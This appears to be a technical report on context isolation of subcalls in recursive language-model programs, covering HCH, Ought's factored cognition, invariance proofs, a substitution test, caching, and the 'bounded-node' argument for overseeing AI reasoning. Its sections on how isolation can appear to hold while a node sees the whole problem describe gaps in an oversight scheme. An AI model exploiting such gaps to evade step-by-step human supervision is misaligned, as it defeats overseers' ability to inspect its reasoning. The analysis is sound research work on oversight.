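# Context isolation of subcalls in recursive language-model programs

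## Recursive question answering and what each copy in HCH sees

A recursive language-model program answers a question by breaking it into smaller questions, sending each to a language model as a separate request, and combining the answers. The model can break up the smaller questions in turn, so the work forms a tree with the original question at the top. Much of the interest in such programs among AI safety researchers comes from HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealised tree in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can do the same. Each copy receives only the question from the person who asks it. Context isolation applies the same restriction to a program's subcalls. Many working programs with the same structure pass down more, sometimes everything the asking model has read and written so far.

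### What a language model reads

A language model processes text as tokens, each typically a short word or a fragment of a longer one. It takes a sequence of tokens and produces one more. The software around the model appends the new token, feeds the sequence back in, and repeats this until a stopping condition holds. When a model reasons step by step before it answers, it writes its reasoning in this same sequence, and researchers call that text a chain of thought.

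The context is all the text that the model can read when it produces its next token. The model also has what it learned in training, but its only information about the particular case is in the context. The context has a maximum length, which *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives as 272,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5. The paper also reports that the quality of GPT-5's answers fell long before that limit. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 in one test where the input was only 32,000 tokens long but the answer depended on nearly every pair of entries in it.

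Their remedy is a program that keeps the long input out of the model's context by storing it as a variable in a Python session. The program gives the model the input's length and its opening, and the model can then write code that cuts the text into pieces and calls a language model (here the smaller GPT-5-mini) on each piece. On the same test the score rose to 58.0. Without the extra calls the same program scored 43.9, so they account for only part of the gain. In both versions, the surrounding code assembles the text the model reads on each call, sends it, collects the output and moves on to the next step.

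Each run of the model is a node of the tree and has its own context. The node that receives the original question is the root. When a node sends a request to another node, the request is a subcall and its text is a subquestion. The node that asks is the parent, and the node that answers is the child.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, describe close to the simplest mechanism for isolating subcalls. The model makes a subcall by writing a subquestion between two reserved markers. The program then suspends the parent's text and runs the model on the subquestion alone until it writes an answer between two other markers. The program appends that answer to the parent's text, discards the rest of the child's text, and resumes the parent. If the parent had written *y* before the subquestion *q*, it resumes with *y* followed by *f(q)*, where *f* is the whole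 recursive procedure. Children can make subcalls of their own, so the texts form a stack, and only the top one is in the model's context at any moment.

### A multiplication, split among workers

Ought is a non-profit research organisation that has studied whether a group of people can do hard intellectual work when each of them sees very little of it. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through a small example with people in place of models. The question is "What is 351 * 5019?", and each worker has fifteen minutes.

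The root worker opens a workspace with the question at the top, an empty body and an empty space for her reply. She asks "What is 300 * 5019?", and the answer, 1,505,700, appears in the body. She then asks "What is 50 * 5019?" and gets 250,950. That leaves a single 5019, which needs no multiplying, so her last subquestion is "What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019?" She gives the answer, 1,761,669, as her reply.

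A different worker handles each subquestion, in a workspace with the same layout. The worker who receives "What is 50 * 5019?" sees that question at the top and nothing below it, so she doesn't see the number 351. She could split the question again, for example into 5 * 5019 and a multiplication by ten, but she cannot tell what the product is for.

Ought writes the procedure as *f(x, n) = H(x, H limited to n)*, where *H* is a worker, *x* the task and *n* the number of calls to workers that the whole tree may use. The root worker divides these calls among her subquestions. Only she reads *x*, unless she copies it into a subquestion. In a simpler scheme from the same taxonomy, workers take turns at a single task, and each reads the task and the partial answer left by the previous worker.

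Even the root worker may not be a single person. Subcalls take time, and a person waiting for the answers would keep thinking past her fifteen minutes. Ought's preferred fix stops the clock at each subcall and gives the workspace to a new person when the answer arrives, which discards anything the earlier worker had in mind but did not write down.

### HCH

If the budget *n* has no limit, Ought's recursive scheme becomes HCH. Paul Christiano first published a definition of HCH in January 2016 and reposted it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In this definition, a human called Hugh has access to a question-answering machine. When the machine receives a question Q, it perfectly imitates the answer that Hugh would give if he could consult the machine himself. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, and that copy can consult another.

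A copy of Hugh can't see the work of the Hugh who called it. The post doesn't state this as a rule, but it follows from the definition, in which the machine imitates Hugh answering Q and only Q varies between calls. Another version of *Humans Consulting HCH* has the machine imitate what the human would do "if asked that question", which has the same effect. The copy has Hugh's education and habits of mind, but it lacks the notes its parent has made since starting work and doesn't know why the parent is asking. If Hugh types the same Q while working on two unrelated problems, the two calls are identical, so the machine's answers are too, or at least come from the same distribution if Hugh doesn't always answer the same way.

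Hugh decides what goes into Q. In the comments under Christiano's post, a reader called Vaniver points out that Hugh could include a count of how far a question has been subdivided, or even "the whole stack trace so far", meaning the full chain of questions above it. A copy that receives such a Q knows a great deal about its parent's problem, but only because the parent wrote it down. HCH fixes this route for information without limiting the amount. The definition also doesn't limit how long a copy may think, though another commenter, Rafael Harth, treats thinking time as a second parameter alongside the choice of human.

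Replying to someone who could not see how the recursion ever ends, Vaniver explained that it ends if Hugh answers the questions he can and splits up only those he cannot. If he passes every question on unchanged, the recursion never ends and nobody does any work. For example, if Hugh cannot prove a conjecture, he might ask for proofs of lemmas A, B and C. The copy given lemma A might ask for smaller lemmas, and so on until some copy sees a proof. Christiano accepts that if the questions never become simple enough to answer directly, the definition does not specify a single HCH, because more than one set of answers satisfies it. He would not count on any method to find a good set unaided.

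Christiano offered HCH, despite its problems, as the best way he had of specifying "a human's enlightened judgment". HCH cannot be built, so his post also defines versions that could be, including one for any prediction algorithm P. That version answers a question with P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting the same system. If P is a language model, a program that lets the model call itself on subquestions roughly approximates the HCH tree. Christiano adds that such a system cannot be more capable than the predictor inside it, and that he does not know whether it would be as capable.

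### The bounded-node claim

The human in HCH is like a worker hired through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. The worker sees only a question of reasonable length, thinks for a short while, then either answers or writes subquestions for other workers. They all communicate in ordinary language, so somebody else can read all their messages.

This picture rests on the claim that many nodes of limited size produced the answer, and that none of them read enough to produce it alone. This report calls that the bounded-node claim.

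In the multiplication example, any of the workers could have done the whole calculation with a pencil had they known what it was. HCH's proponents have larger problems in mind. One commenter asked Christiano what HCH could solve with ten levels, ten subquestions per person and a day for each person to think. A full tree of that size has more than a billion nodes. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could also pass around pointers to large pieces of data, though he acknowledged that most people are less optimistic. The commenter was unconvinced, since a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

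The claim, if true, would help people oversee machines. In a 2018 talk on its Factored Cognition project, Ought contrasted two ways of supervising a machine. Developers can train it to get good results, which gives them only indirect control over how it reaches decisions, or they can supervise the reasoning itself, in small steps that people would endorse. Ought's workspaces are designed for the second approach. Each workspace is isolated from the others except for incoming questions and the answers to subquestions, and if a different person handles each one for a short time, no unobserved state can accumulate. Any bad outcome would then have to result from a series of steps that humans had endorsed. Ought said this was far from a guarantee of good behaviour, but a much better place to start.

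Context isolation also helps people find mistakes. Ought's chief executive, who comments online as stuhlmueller, describes tools that record the substeps of a computation, such as one that answers "Did this paper use a placebo? If so, what was it?" A person can open any step, read its inputs and outputs, and find where things went wrong. This depends on the record of inputs being complete. If a step had read the entire paper but the record showed only one paragraph, the record would be a poor guide to why the step gave its answer.

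Inspecting a tree node by node can miss some failures, as Ought acknowledges in its taxonomy. Every worker may act sensibly on what she sees while the computation goes wrong, because nobody sees all of it. This problem can arise in trees where the bounded-node claim holds. A different problem arises when the claim only appears to hold.

### Two programs with the same tree

Two programmers could each build the earlier multiplication example with a language model at every node. If both programs start from 351 * 5019, make the same three subcalls and log the same answers, their diagrams of questions and answers will be identical. But one program could start each child with only its subquestion, while the other starts each child with a copy of the parent's entire transcript, followed by the subquestion.

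| Subquestion | What the child reads if isolated | What the child reads if it inherits the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| What is 300 * 5019? | That line | The original question, then that line |
| What is 50 * 5019? | That line | The original question, the earlier subquestion with its answer, then that line |
| What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019? | That line | The original question, both earlier subquestions with their answers, then that line |

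Every inheriting child reads the original question, which isolated children don't receive, so it could work out 1,761,669 immediately, regardless of how it answers its own line.

Isolated and inheriting children respond differently to an earlier mistake. Suppose the child that handles 300 * 5019 slips and returns 1,505,600. An isolated child that gets the final addition will add the wrong number as given and return 1,761,569. Anyone who checks the log can trace the error to its source. An inheriting child might notice that the total does not fit 351 * 5019 and return the correct 1,761,669 instead. The user is better off, but the log now contains a sum that does not follow from its addends, and the answer came from a node that could see the whole problem.

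Both designs exist in commercial software. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, part of its documentation for developers who build on Claude models, describes an ordinary subagent that starts with a fresh context and gets from its parent only the prompt that the parent writes for it. The context also holds the subagent's own instructions, its tool definitions and, by default, a project file. The same page describes a fork, which copies the conversation so far. In both cases, the parent receives only the final message. Anthropic lists this benefit under "context isolation", and the term fits if the aim is to keep the child's working out of the parent's context, but what matters for HCH is how much of the parent's context reaches the child.

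In an intermediate variant that Yang, Srebro and Li define, every child reads the root's prompt before its own subquestion, but not the rest of what its parent wrote. A recursive computation can also be written without separate calls. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the evaluation of add(square(double(2)), 1), with arithmetic modulo 10, both as nested calls and as one flat trace. The results are 4, 6 and 7 in either layout. A model working through the flat trace has the outer expression in its context while it doubles the 2, whereas a model in the nested version has only double(2).

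A record of which node asked each question and what answer it received doesn't show what each node had read. For any particular child, we need to know whether it would have given the same answer to the same subquestion if everything else in the parent's context had changed.

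## What it means for a subcall to be isolated

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, by Yang and colleagues, describes a call-and-return mechanism in which a child's answer cannot depend on anything in the parent's context except the subquestion. This isolation comes entirely from how the surrounding program stores and displays text, so it holds regardless of how the model behaves.

### The stack

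The stack of texts starts with only the root's prompt. Each time the model finishes writing a call or a return in the top text, the program updates the stack by one of two rules, written here with the top on the right:

- Call: [..., *y* + call(*q*)] becomes [..., *y*, *q*]
- Return: [..., *p*, *y* + return(*a*)] becomes [..., *p* + *a*]

Here *y* is the top text up to the call or return, *q* is the subquestion, *a* is the answer and *p* is the suspended parent's text. When the root returns, there is no text beneath it, so the program outputs *a* and stops. If the model writes something other than a call or a return, or if a child never returns, the procedure has no defined output.

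Evaluating add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of each result, takes at most three texts. The table follows the layout of the traces in Yang and colleagues' *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, where a node records the value of each argument when that value becomes available.

| Event | Suspended texts | Text the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| The root starts | None | add(square(double(2)), 1) |
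| The root calls its first argument | add(square(double(2)), 1) x := | square(double(2)) |
| The child calls its own argument | add(square(double(2)), 1) x := and square(double(2)) x := | double(2) |
| The grandchild returns 4 | add(square(double(2)), 1) x := | square(double(2)) x := 4 |
| The child returns 6 | None | add(square(double(2)), 1) x := 6 |

The root then fills in its second argument, 1, and returns 7. It never receives the 4 from which the child computed the 6.

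Under the basic call rule, the program removes the subquestion *q* from the parent's text when it makes the call. When the parent resumes, it has the answer but must infer from its earlier text what the answer is about. Yang and colleagues define a variant called question preservation, which leaves a copy of *q* in the parent's text. The child starts from *q* alone in both cases.

### Observation functions and invariance

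The stack is one way of deciding what a model may read. To compare it with others, Yang and colleagues distinguish the complete sequence from the visible context. The complete sequence *x* contains every token written so far in the computation, including those written by children that have already returned. An observation function Π maps *x* to the visible context, which is the text the model reads before it writes its next token. The model's rule *g* then chooses the next token, *g*(Π(*x*)), and the program appends it to *x*.

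The function Π reduces a sequence *x* to the part the model can see. The only condition on Π is that Π(Π(*x*)) = Π(*x*), meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. In ordinary chain of thought, Π(*x*) = *x*, so the model reads the whole sequence. In the recursive program, Π replays the calls and returns in *x* and keeps only the text at the top of the stack. A sliding window that shows the model the last thousand tokens would also meet the condition.

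Invariance is then a property of a prediction rule *p*, considered as a function of the complete sequence. The rule is invariant under Π on a set of training sequences *X* if, for every *x* in *X* and every other sequence *x′*,

Π(*x*) = Π(*x′*) implies *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x′*).

If the visible text stays the same, changing the rest of the sequence does not change the prediction. The second sequence *x′* can be any sequence, including one unlike any in training.

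A model that only receives Π(*x*) satisfies this automatically. Its prediction is *g*(Π(*x*)), and if Π(*x*) and Π(*x′*) are the same text, *g* has the same input both times. The definition concerns single tokens, but it extends to whole answers. A child starts from *q*, so its first token depends only on *q*. Its second token depends on *q* and the first token, and so on to the end. If the child makes subcalls of its own, the same reasoning applies to each of them, so their answers bring in nothing from further up the tree. (If the model picks tokens at random, what stays fixed is the probability of each answer.)

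To see what this guarantees, suppose the root works from the inside out. It sends double(2) to a child, receives 4, and sends square(4) to another child. A second root starts from multiply(square(double(7)), 3). Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 4 modulo 10, so this root also sends square(4).

| Original problem | The square(4) child reads, if isolated | The model reads in one flat trace | Final answer |
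|---|---|---|---|
| add(square(double(2)), 1) | square(4) | add(square(double(2)), 1), double(2), 4, square(4) | 7 |
| multiply(square(double(7)), 3) | square(4) | multiply(square(double(7)), 3), double(7), 4, square(4) | 8 |

The final answer correctly changes from 7 to 8. If the isolated child gives 6 in the first problem, it must also give 6 in the second, because it receives the same text both times. A model that reads the flat trace may well give 6 both times too, but it doesn't have to. Its rule for this step might be to add 5 to the last number in the original expression, which gives 6 in the first problem and 8 in the second. That rule is silly, but nobody could distinguish it from squaring using the first problem alone.

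Invariance guarantees that a child behaves the same way only when the text of its subquestion is the same, so its scope depends on how the parent words its subquestions. In the layout of the first table, the root passes down the whole argument, so the two problems would produce the subquestions square(double(2)) and square(double(7)). These have the same answer, but because their text differs, the child could still behave differently on them.

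An invariant child can still be wrong, for example if it always answers 5 to square(4). Yang and colleagues prove that if an invariant rule is correct on its training sequences, it is also correct on every new sequence whose visible text appeared in training. The result does not cover subquestions the model has never encountered.

### Access and use

A child is isolated if it cannot read the extra text, and invariant if that text makes no difference to its answer. An isolated child is invariant because text it cannot read cannot affect its answer. An inheriting child can read the text and may or may not use it. In *How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, a two-page summary of the later paper, Yang, Li and colleagues say that the recursive model satisfies invariance by construction, whereas a model that reads the full trace can represent the invariant rule but also shorter rules that break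 it.

Yang and colleagues prove in their full paper that a model can read everything and still ignore what is outside the subproblem. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, scores every earlier token at each step and draws on those with high scores. The proof assumes an idealised version that draws only on the highest-scoring token. For any rule an isolated child uses to pick its next token, they construct a transformer that reads the complete trace and always picks the same token. It needs only a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters.

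The construction uses the call and return markers to identify the tokens in the current subproblem, then subtracts a penalty from the score of every other token. If the original scores all lie between −Γ and Γ, a penalty of 2Γ + 1 is enough, because the highest score outside the subproblem is then below the lowest score inside it. The outside text is still in the model's input but has no effect on its output.

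The fact that a child inherits its parent's context therefore doesn't show whether the context influenced its answer. The theorem establishes that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them, and training often produces others, as a later section describes. The two properties therefore need different kinds of evidence. A programmer can establish isolation by reading the code that assembles each child's input, but has to run an inheriting child to find out whether it is invariant.

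### The substitution test

To test whether subcalls are isolated, a tester takes a subcall from a real computation, keeps the subquestion exactly as it was, replaces the parent's context with a different one, and runs the subcall again. The tester repeats this for many subcalls and replacement contexts and counts how often the answer changes.

For an isolated child, a tester can finish the test before the model runs by comparing the two inputs character by character. If the program works as intended, the inputs are identical. This simpler check can catch a program that its developers believe is isolated but that adds something to each child's input.

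Replacing the parent's context is an informative test of an inheriting child only if either the original context or its replacement points to an answer different from the subquestion's own. For example, after the slip in the earlier multiplication, the root asks "What is 1505600 + 250950 + 5019?", and an inheriting child might answer with the correct product, 1,761,669, instead of the sum. If the tester replaces the parent's context with a shop's accounts in which those three figures are the real amounts, the child should answer with the sum. The change in its answer would show that the original problem had influenced it. Without the slip, the sum and the product would have been equal, and the same swap would probably have revealed nothing.

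The condition under test can also be stated in terms of probability. Let *Q* be the subquestion, *C* the rest of the parent's context and *A* the child's answer. The child passes if *A* is independent of *C* given *Q*:

P(*A* = *a* | *Q* = *q*, *C* = *c*) = P(*A* = *a* | *Q* = *q*) for every *a*, *q* and *c*.

A subcall is isolated if, once we know the subquestion *Q*, learning the context *C* does not improve our prediction of the answer *A*. Equivalently, I(*A*; *C* | *Q*) = 0, where I is the conditional mutual information, the average number of bits we learn about the answer from the context when we already know the subquestion.

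The second form also measures how badly a child fails to be isolated. Suppose a subquestion is asked in two equally likely contexts. If the child always answers 6 in both, its answer doesn't depend on the context and I is 0. If it always answers 6 in the first and 8 in the second, the context determines the answer and I is 1 bit. If it answers 6 in 90% of runs in the first context and 50% in the second, and 8 otherwise, I is about 0.15 bits.

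A log of ordinary runs gives misleading estimates of these quantities. Parents write their subquestions in response to their contexts, so a long subquestion will usually occur in the log with only one context. *C* then doesn't vary given *Q*, and the estimate of I is zero even for a child that depends heavily on the context it inherits. The tester has to choose the contexts independently of the subquestion, which is why the test substitutes them.

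### Noise and control runs

Language models give different answers to identical inputs. A model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so one might expect the answers to stop varying.

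A model's answers to the same prompt often vary even when it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers store numbers with limited precision: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A much smaller discrepancy can reverse the ranking of two almost equally probable tokens, after which the answers diverge.

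The lab calls the missing property batch invariance. It is like the invariance of a subcall, except that the result must stay the same when the server's other requests change, rather than when the parent's context changes. Fixing the random seed isn't enough to provide it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed makes the random choices in sampling repeatable, but the numerical differences go away only if the server uses routines whose results don't depend on the batch.

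Noise of either kind can make an isolated child appear to leak. If a child answers 6 in 90% of runs and 8 in the rest, regardless of context, two separate runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who ran the child once in each context and counted the differences would wrongly attribute these disagreements to the context.

To correct for this, the tester also does control runs, which repeat the child with the same subquestion and the same context to measure how often it disagrees with itself. Both contexts need their own controls, because a context can make the child more erratic. In the earlier example, where the child answers 6 in 90% of runs in one context and 50% in the other, runs from different contexts disagree 50% of the time. Two runs within the second context also disagree 50% of the time, so a tester who used only those as controls would wrongly conclude that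 the context had no effect. Two runs within the first context disagree 18% of the time, so the average of the two control rates is 34%. Subtracting this from 50% leaves 16 percentage points, which are the effect of the context. With two possible answers, this excess always equals the square of the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.4².

Prose answers need a different measure because two runs rarely produce the same sentence. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) developed a test for any change to a model's input, so it applies directly to a change of parent context. They draw *k* answers with the original input and *k* with the altered one. They then use a second model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity between pairs of answers. Pairs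 of original answers show the model's normal variation, and pairs with one answer from each group also show any effect of the change.

To test whether the difference between these two sets of similarities is larger than chance would produce, they pool all 2*k* answers, divide them at random into two new groups, and recompute the difference. They repeat this *B* times. If the change had no effect, the random groupings should often produce a difference at least as large as the original. The p-value is (1 + the number of random groupings that do) / (1 + *B*), and a small value is evidence that the change had an effect. The procedure needs no model calls beyond the first 2*k*, which are the main expense.

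A high p-value means only that the test detected no shift in meaning under the chosen measure of similarity, as Rauba and colleagues say explicitly. It does not establish that the child is invariant. Rare effects are easy to miss even when the answers are single digits and there is no noise. If one replacement context in a hundred would change the answer, fifty random swaps will all leave it unchanged about 60% of the time. It takes about 300 swaps to reduce that chance to 5%. Somebody who wants an inheriting child to pass could also unintentionally choose replacements that are unlikely to change its answer.

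The test can also flag differences that don't matter. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) addresses cases where standard tests correctly detect a difference in responses, but the user would consider the change to the prompt irrelevant. It proposes comparing the change of interest with changes the user has already accepted as harmless. For subcalls, these might include reformatting the paragraphs of the parent's context or replacing a few of its words with synonyms. If reformatting alters a child's answers, the child is not strictly invariant, because something other than the subquestion affected them. But a tester who wants to know whether the *content* of the parent's problem influenced the child should look for a larger effect than reformatting produces.

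### A parent that copies everything

A subcall can be isolated and still receive its parent's whole context, because the parent can paste that context into the subquestion. One of Christiano's commenters suggested that Hugh might do this with the full chain of questions above him. The child then has everything an inheriting child would have, but it is still isolated by definition because the subquestion is all it reads from the parent. It also passes the substitution test, because the test holds the subquestion fixed and changing the parent's original context does not change the copy in the subquestion.

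The formula doesn't detect this either. If *Q* contains all of *C*, then *C* adds no information about the answer once *Q* is known, so I(*A*; *C* | *Q*) is zero for every child, even one that ignores the nominal question and works on the parent's problem instead.

The loophole is realistic. Yang and colleagues introduced their variant in which every child reads the root's prompt as an alternative to having the model copy that prompt into each subquestion. If the model had copied it, each child could have read the same words in the same order, but the prompt would have counted as part of the subquestion rather than as outside context. A tester who swaps the root's prompt would therefore find leakage only when the program supplies the prompt.

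One experiment uses this variant on satisfiability puzzles, where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a set of constraints. The model tries a value for one variable, calls itself on the simplified puzzle, and tries the opposite value if that fails. Each child call receives the original puzzle, the assignment so far, and the remaining constraints. The remaining constraints are in principle enough to decide the branch, but the original puzzle is included so that every subtask keeps access to the overall objective.

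A tester therefore has to decide in advance which text counts as the subquestion. Even then, the test detects only influence that bypasses the subquestion. The parent can still send any amount of text through the subquestion unless a separate requirement limits the size of each node's input.

### Reusing stored answers

If an answer depends only on the subquestion, a program can save it and reuse it whenever the same subquestion comes up, even in an unrelated problem. Programmers call this caching, or memoization when it applies to the results of a function. Ought proposes doing the same with human workers, using a system that keeps a table of every input a worker has received and the response she gave, and checks the table before hiring anyone.

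Recursive programs often repeat the same subcalls, so storing and reusing their results, called memoization, can save a lot of computation. For example, a program that finds each Fibonacci number by recursively computing and adding the two before it makes 2,692,537 calls to find the thirtieth number, but only 31 of those calls are distinct. Yang and colleagues remark that repeated subcalls may increase the amount of text their recursive model generates and that memoization, which their basic model doesn't include, can reduce it.

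Ought extends this idea with pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data. A worker can open a pointer to read the data, or pass it on unopened. If she responds without opening it, her response could not have depended on the data, so the system can reuse the response for any other data in its place. For example, she can find the length of a list by splitting off the first item, asking for the length of the remainder, and adding one, without looking at the item. Her responses then work for a list of names as well as for a list of prices. This is the same reasoning as for isolated subcalls, applied to parts of a single workspace.

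When a subcall inherits its parent's context, a stored answer is safe to reuse only if that context matches as well as the subquestion, and two parents rarely have the same context. Chat services have the same problem, with the user's latest message as the subquestion and the earlier conversation as the context. Many use semantic caching, which reuses a stored response when a new request is similar in meaning to an old one. *MeanCache* (2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to draw a line in Python and follows up with "Change the color to red". Another user might send nearly the same follow-up about something else, and the stored response would be wrong. In a test with 250 queries, a cache called GPTCache wrongly reused a stored response 54 times, while MeanCache, which also checks that the preceding queries match, did so three times.

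Checking the earlier conversation is harder when the match is only approximate. In *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a stored response would be acceptable from the similarity of the requests and of the conversations before them. These predictions scored between 0.62 and 0.74 on five sets of conversations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They instead trained a system to estimate the risk of each reuse from past judgements. With 1,000 stored entries, the system's acceptable reuse avoided 35–41% of the cost of generating responses, compared with at most 22–25% for earlier methods. The system still has to estimate a risk that doesn't arise when an isolated child receives exactly the same subquestion twice.

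Caching a child's answer is safe only if the answer depends on nothing outside the subquestion, so isolating the child from its parent isn't enough. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) points out that semantic caching assumes outputs depend solely on the prompt, and that this assumption is false for many programs in which models use tools. For example, if a child looks up a share price, its answer will be out of date by the next day even though the subquestion hasn't changed.

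A program that ignores these conditions can also introduce leakage. Suppose an inheriting child receives "What is 1505600 + 250950 + 5019?", corrects the earlier slip, and returns 1,761,669. If the program stores that answer under the subquestion alone, it will return 1,761,669 to the next parent that sends the same subquestion, even if that parent's numbers are correct and its context contains no multiplication.

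## Why isolated nodes and bounded nodes are different things

Isolation limits where a child's text can come from. It doesn't limit how much text there is, and the bounded-node claim needs that limit too. Written out as an argument, the claim has three premises:

1. Size: every node reads at most *B* tokens, and *B* is well below what the whole task needs.
2. Isolation: a child gets nothing from its parent except the subquestion.
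3. Insufficiency: no node could give the final answer from what it reads.

If all of these hold, the tree produced the answer and no single node did.

Insufficiency matters most. If no node could have answered alone, and the program is right more often than chance, several nodes must have contributed. Size and isolation are mainly reasons to believe that no node could have answered alone. A node that reads little may lack something the answer depends on, and if the node is isolated, we can tell from its subquestion what it lacked.

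The root always gives the final answer from what it reads, including its children's answers, so the insufficiency premise has to mean that the root could not have answered without them. In the earlier multiplication example, the root worker reads 351 * 5019 before she makes any subcall, and she could work it out with a pencil. The argument therefore fails at the root, even though every other worker in that tree is isolated and reads a single line. Isolating the children more strictly would not help, since the root reads the original question in any program.

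### What inheritance does to each premise

A fork starts the child with its parent's full context, so the isolation premise is false. The size and insufficiency premises are weaker for a fork but may still be true.

Suppose the root's transcript is 20,000 tokens long and every node below it adds 5,000 tokens of its own. A forked node at depth *d* then reads 20,000 + 5,000*d* tokens. An isolated node with a 300-token subquestion reads 5,300 at every depth.

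| Depth | Tokens a forked node reads | Tokens an isolated node reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the root) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 25,000 | 5,300 |
| 3 | 35,000 | 5,300 |
| 6 | 50,000 | 5,300 |

If *B* is 60,000, the forked tree satisfies the size premise through depth 8 and violates it at depth 9. A shallow tree of forks can therefore be bounded, but confirming this requires checking its depth and the length of the root's transcript.

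The constant 5,300 also depends on an assumption about the total length of the children's answers. Isolation controls the text a node receives from its parent, but the node also reads the answers its own children return. If an isolated node makes 100 subcalls and each returns 1,000 tokens, the node reads 100,000 tokens of answers.

A node may be unable to give the final answer because it lacks information or because the problem is too hard to solve in one context. Inheriting the parent's context supplies the missing information but doesn't make the problem easier. A child that inherits the question 351 * 5019 can answer it immediately. But if the original question asks for a proof too hard for any single run of the model to find, a child that inherits the entire transcript probably won't find it either.

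### Small but not isolated, isolated but not small

The two properties occur in every combination.

| | Every node is small | Some nodes are large |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | The multiplication workers below the root, who each read one line | Copies of Hugh that receive "the whole stack trace so far" inside the question |
| Not isolated | The satisfiability program, in which every child also reads the original puzzle | A fork at depth 6, which reads 50,000 tokens |

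The formal definition of isolation also sets no limit on size. Yang and colleagues' observation function, which selects the text a model sees, can return text of any length. A sliding window over the last thousand tokens fixes the size, but a child's window may still include the end of its parent's notes.

The satisfiability program shows that a small context guarantees little. Yang and colleagues trained it with a limit of 4,096 tokens per context. In one example, five scientists decide whether to join a project, subject to five conditions. One child's subquestion is just "Alice=True, Carol=True", which can't be answered without the puzzle, so the program supplies the puzzle too. The child finds that the fourth condition forbids Alice and Carol from both joining and returns "No".

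That child could also have settled the whole puzzle. The first four conditions rule out all four ways of including or excluding Alice and Carol, so no set of decisions works. The node is small but contains all the information required for the final answer.

On harder puzzles, with 31 to 50 conditions, it is more plausible that a single node could not solve the problem alone. Four larger models that received the whole puzzle in an ordinary prompt scored between 46.4% and 52.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The recursive program scored 64% on 100 such puzzles. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers had trained the recursive model on search traces and only prompted the others. It still suggests that a tree can do more than its nodes could alone, even when every node reads the original problem.

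The opposite corner of the table comes from the comments on Christiano's post, where Vaniver gave a practical reason for letting Hugh pass down the chain of questions above him. Suppose question A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. If a copy of Hugh receives only question A, he cannot tell that another copy further up is already working on it, so the recursion never ends. Seeing the chain lets him notice the repetition and stop.

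If each question in the chain takes 300 tokens, including the original, a copy at depth 6 reads seven questions and writes its own 5,000 tokens, for a total of 7,100. At depth 1,000 the total is 305,300, which is more than GPT-5 can hold. HCH has no maximum depth, so no value of *B* is large enough for every tree. If Hugh also passes down everybody's notes, the copies are still isolated in form, but they read as much as forks do, and there is no bound on that amount.

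Even the 7,100-token version is a problem for the argument, because the chain begins with the original question. A copy deep in the tree then knows what the whole tree is for and may be able to answer the original question instead of its own. Other ways of dealing with loops need less context. Vaniver's other suggestion, a count of subdivisions, takes a token or two but can only stop a loop at a preset depth. Another commenter, Richard_Kennaway, proposed that Hugh ask only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some fixed ordering, which prevents loops without giving the copies a chain.

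### Total and largest active context

Yang and colleagues measure the size of a recursive computation in two ways. The total context, which they call global space, is the combined length of all the texts on the stack at a given moment, including the suspended ones. The largest active context, or local space, is the greatest length that any one text reaches while the model is reading it. For a stack *S* of texts *s*, the formulas are:

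- Total context: the sum of |*s*| over all *s* in *S*
- Largest active context: the maximum of |*s*|, taken over the whole computation

In the example above, a stack of isolated nodes down to depth 6 holds 20,000 + 6 × 5,300 = 51,800 tokens in total. Its largest active context is the root's own transcript, at 20,000 tokens, so shorter subquestions would not reduce it. The forked stack holds 245,000 tokens in total if the program stores every copy separately, and its largest active context is 50,000. Only the largest active context has to fit in the model's context window, because the program can keep suspended texts in ordinary storage.

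The difference between the measures can be very large. Yang and colleagues trained small models to decide whether a player can force a win from a position in 4 × 4 Go. Across 10,000 test positions, the largest active context was 16,356 tokens for a chain of thought, 595 for a method that erases finished work and keeps only the results, and 54 for the recursive model. In a separate test on positions that need longer searches, recursive computations averaged 9,876 tokens spread over 316 nodes.

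However, a complete board fits in those 54 tokens, and the root node reads the entire problem. Its context is tiny compared with the search but not compared with the problem statement, so whether *B* is "well below what the whole task needs" depends on whether "the whole task" means the search or the problem statement.

### How small the largest active context can be

The paper's first theorem concerns the length of the working. Let *n* be the length of the input and *S* any limit that is at least *n*. A recursive model can then solve every problem that a computer can solve in 2^O(*S*) steps, with no node reading more than O(*S*) tokens, where O(*S*) means at most a fixed multiple of *S*. In the paper's notation:

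TIME(2^O(*S*)) ⊆ RM(O(*S*), ∞, ∞)

The infinity signs mean that the theorem sets no limit on the depth of the recursion or on the number of tokens the model generates.

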